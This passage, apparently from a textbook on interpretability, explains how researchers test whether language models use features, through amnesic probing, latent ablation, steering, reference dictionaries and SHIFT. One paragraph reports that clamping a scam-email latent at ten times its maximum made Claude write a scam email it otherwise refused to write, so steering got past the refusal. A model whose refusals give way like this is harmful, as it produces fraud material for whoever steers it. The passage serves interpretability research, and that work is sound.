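In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used the iterative method on BERT. They removed a grammatical property from the last layer's activations and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In this experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

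| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
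| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing the 12-class part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. BERT's predictions therefore seem to depend on part of speech. Probes also found phrase boundaries far more often than guessing would, but removing them did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and how much removal lowered BERT's accuracy was about 0.09, although six properties are too few to rule out a relationship.

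The result for dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical role in the sentence, is harder to interpret. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses them. But to erase the labels, they had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions did nearly as much damage. When they masked the word, so that BERT had to infer it from context, both removals left accuracy at 4.7%. By their own rule, equal damage means that this test gives no evidence that BERT uses the labels.

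Removing part-of-speech information mostly affected function words. For masked words, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In other examples, "and" became "rotate" and "of" became "say". The larger drop for determiners makes sense because there are few of them, so knowing that a word is a determiner leaves few possibilities, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands.

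A null result at one layer doesn't show that the network never uses a property. When Elazar and colleagues removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, again with masked words, the damage was greatest in the middle layers, 5 to 7. BERT may use phrase boundaries there and carry them along to the last layer.

An earlier experiment gave a more favourable verdict on probes. Belinkov describes how Giulianelli and others (2018) trained a probe to read from a language model whether a verb should be singular or plural, to agree with its subject. Instead of removing this information, they used the probe's gradient to correct it. In its simplest form, such a correction is

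x′ = x − η∇L,

where L is the probe's loss on the correct label, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the activation and η is a small step size. The correction had little effect on the model's predictions in general, but it made the model better at choosing between singular and plural verbs in sentences designed to test agreement. Giulianelli and others concluded that probes can identify information that a model uses.

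Elazar and colleagues concluded that a network does not always use the properties a probe can read from it. This is compatible with the agreement result, since a network may use one such property and ignore another. The agreement experiment also shows why the choice of test sentences matters. Few words in ordinary text depend on whether the subject is singular, so averaging over all words would have hidden the effect.

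### Switching off a neuron or a latent

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes neurons in Pythia models that fire almost exclusively on French text. In a model with 70 million parameters, fixing one such neuron at zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and hardly affected the loss on other text. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the same change raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%.

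Recognising French may matter just as much in the larger model. That model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with about 12,000 in the smaller one, so it may spread the work over many of them. Testing this would require switching off a group of French neurons together.

To switch off a latent, the researcher subtracts what it contributes to the reconstruction:

x′ = x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ.

Suppose x is again (3, 1), and a latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) has an activation of 2. Subtracting the latent's contribution gives (1.8, −0.6), which still has a dot product of 0.6 with the direction. This 0.6 comes from other latents that overlap with this one and from the part of x that the SAE did not reconstruct. Switching off a latent can therefore remove less than projecting out its direction, and a small effect may mean that the same information remains elsewhere in the activation vector.

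A latent's activation can be a poor predictor of its effect on the model's answer. In two prompts for Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues compared each latent's activation with how much switching it off changed the answer, and found a correlation of only 0.12. The correlation was 0.81 for attribution, which multiplies a latent's activation by the derivative of the answer's score with respect to that activation. Attribution takes much less compute than ablating every latent separately, so it is a good way to choose which latents to switch off.

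### Steering with latents and with probe directions

Templeton and colleagues also steered the model by holding a latent at a chosen value c on every token:

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x))dᵢ.

Researchers who changed Claude's behavior by setting a latent's value usually had to choose a value outside the range that occurs in ordinary text. When they set a latent for scam emails to ten times its normal maximum, Claude wrote a scam email that it otherwise refused to write. When they set a latent for internal conflict to twice its maximum, Claude admitted that it could not forget a word the user had asked it to forget.

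They then tested whether simpler directions worked as well. For each of seven concepts, they took the one or two examples that were enough to find the latent, together with contrasting negative examples. They subtracted the mean activation on the negatives from the mean on the positives and tried adding the result at different strengths. For two concepts, gender bias and agreement, this steered the model about as well as the latent did. For the other five (secrecy, sycophancy, errors in code, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), only the latent worked.

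This comparison is biased towards the latents. Templeton and colleagues chose the seven cases because steering with the latent had succeeded, so we can't tell from them how often latents steer well. They also adjusted the strengths by hand and judged the outputs informally. The simple directions came from very few examples, and the difference between two texts includes unrelated differences as well as the intended one. Templeton and colleagues accept that other methods may do as well or better with more data, as the difference of means did in AxBench. The comparison supports only the conclusion that an existing dictionary helps when examples are scarce.

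A direction's failure to steer is also weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between the difference of means and one close to Fisher's discriminant. A stronger push changes more of the model's behaviour, so they compared all directions at the same side effect,

K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) over neutral sentences,

where p₀ and p₁ are the model's predictions for the next token without and with steering, and KL measures how far apart they are.

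In all three models, the direction that best detected truthfulness, when used for steering, shifted the model's preference towards true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did, although the difference of means detected it less well. For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as the difference of means, but directions between the two steered better than either. Much of that gain disappeared when the texts for probing and steering matched, so the best steering direction depends on the test as well as the model.

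### A reference dictionary for one task

When a dictionary gives poor control over a model, the problem may be the dictionary or the test. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) addressed this by building a dictionary from labels to use as a reference. They tested GPT-2 small on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where it should predict "Mary".

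Three attributes describe each prompt: the name to predict, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The reference dictionary has a vector for each value of each attribute, so it rebuilds an activation for this prompt as

x̂ = average activation + v(answer is Mary) + v(repeated name is John) + v(answer comes first).

Makelov and colleagues measure performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". To test whether a dictionary is sufficient, they replace the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions of them. If the logit difference is normally 3.0 and falls to 2.7, the reconstructions preserve 90% of it.

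To test whether what the dictionary captured is necessary, they remove it and keep the rest:

x′ = average activation + (x − x̂).

Suppose this lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 0.6, while replacing the whole activation with the average lowers it to 0. The removal then causes 2.4/3.0, or 80%, of the full drop. A dictionary can pass the first test and fail the second if its reconstruction contains enough information for the task but the part it missed also contains that information.

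A third test measures control, meaning how well a researcher can change one attribute, such as the name to predict, by swapping a few dictionary entries. The researcher compares the resulting change in output with the change from inserting the real activation from a prompt with the other name. Makelov and colleagues also count the swapped entries and measure the size of the edit, because anyone can change the output by replacing nearly everything. This matters because SAEs with largely random directions can score well on causal editing. A search chooses the entries separately for each prompt, so the test doesn't depend on whether anyone can interpret them.

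The reference dictionary did well on all these tests, which shows that a good solution exists for this task. SAEs had interpretable latents but gave less control over the model, especially when trained on general text. Makelov and colleagues also found that when an activation contains two relevant attributes, an SAE tends to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference is slight. Because of this effect, which they call occlusion, a network may use a feature for which the SAE has no latent.

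Researchers can use this kind of reference only for tasks whose relevant attributes they already know. They may also undervalue a dictionary that divides the task in a different but equally useful way. The first three tests reduce this risk because they don't require latents to match the chosen attributes.

### Removing unwanted signals from a classifier

Interventions can also improve a classifier. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects the latents that influence a classifier and switches off those that seem irrelevant to its task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether a text describes a doctor or a nurse, partly from the person's gender. Someone using SHIFT would switch off latents that detect feminine pronouns and keep those related to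 the work.

In the simplest case, the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the activation, w·x + b, and each latent adds fᵢ(x)(w·dᵢ) to it. Suppose a positive score means "nurse" and a negative score means "doctor". For a text about a female surgeon, a pronoun latent might add 1.5 and a surgery latent −0.9, with nothing else contributing. The score is 0.6, so the classifier predicts "nurse". Removing the pronoun latent lowers the score to −0.9 and changes the prediction to "doctor".

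Marks and colleagues report that a classifier generalised better after they switched off the irrelevant latents. This is evidence that the classifier was using them, since removing an unused signal would have changed nothing. SHIFT also has a practical advantage over removing gender with probes, because it doesn't need gender labels for the training texts. It relies instead on a person's judgement of the latents, so a misleading description could lead someone to remove the wrong signal. Success on one classifier is also limited evidence about the whole dictionary. Chanin's audit found that a benchmark based on this kind of removal ranked SAEs poorly when checked against known features.

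### What can mislead an intervention

Networks sometimes have backup mechanisms. When Wang and others worked out how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, they found attention heads that take over copying the name if the usual heads are switched off. Elazar and colleagues found that removed information can also reappear in later layers. When they removed part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Those layers may have used nonlinear traces that the removal left behind, or worked out the part of speech again from other positions. A small effect from removing a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. As a control, researchers can fit new probes after the removal, including at later layers. If the information has returned, they can remove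 it there too, or switch off the suspected backups at the same time.

An intervention can also disrupt a network simply by giving it activations unlike any it normally processes. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that every projection shortens the activation, so repeated projections can leave very little of it. Steering can lengthen the activation instead. In the two-number example, raising the latent from 2 to 20 turns (3, 1) into (13.8, 15.4), which is more than six times as long. Templeton and colleagues found that extreme values, such as 100 times a latent's maximum, typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Replacing a value with its average, or with one from a real prompt, keeps the activation closer to normal than setting it to zero or to an extreme.

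Random directions are the other control for this problem. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" to make them admit when they could not answer a question. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, this raised the share that turned into "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by only 1 to 9 points, so the increase depended on the direction chosen. Steering also corrected 3% to 11% of the wrong answers to questions that the models sometimes got right, but random directions corrected 6% to 9%, so there is no evidence that the chosen direction helped the models recall facts.

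Side effects on correlated features are harder to exclude. Removing a word's grammatical role may also remove information about its position, because subjects tend to come early in English sentences. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, therefore makes evidence from an intervention conditional on how selective the intervention is. Elazar and colleagues checked for side effects by giving BERT the correct label for each word after the removal and retraining the part of the model after that point. When they restored the 12-class part of speech, accuracy rose from 62% to 97%, so the loss of that property could account for the damage. When they restored dependency labels, accuracy reached only 74%, which suggests that the removal had taken other information as well. This control somewhat overstates the recovery, because adding labels and retraining improved even the undamaged model by 3 to 4 points.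 A researcher can also probe for related properties before and after the removal, and measure side effects on unrelated text, as Sadeghi and Becker did.

Finally, steering can work through a path that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose the first number of an activation is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses that number. The second number is 0 on every real input, but changing it would change the output. The direction w = (0.71, 0.71) detects the concept perfectly, because w·x is 0.71 when the concept is present and −0.71 when it is absent. Moving the activation along w until w·x falls from 0.71 to −0.71 turns (1, 0) into (0, −1), which changes the output only because the second number changed. Projecting out w is misleading for the same reason, because it turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5).

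The control is to replace the whole activation with one from a real prompt in which the concept is absent. In this example, that gives (−1, 0) and the output stays the same, so the network was not using the concept at this point. In their test of control, Makelov and colleagues compare the effect of each edit with that of a complete replacement. If an edit along one direction changes the output much more than the complete replacement does, it has probably activated a path that real inputs do not activate.
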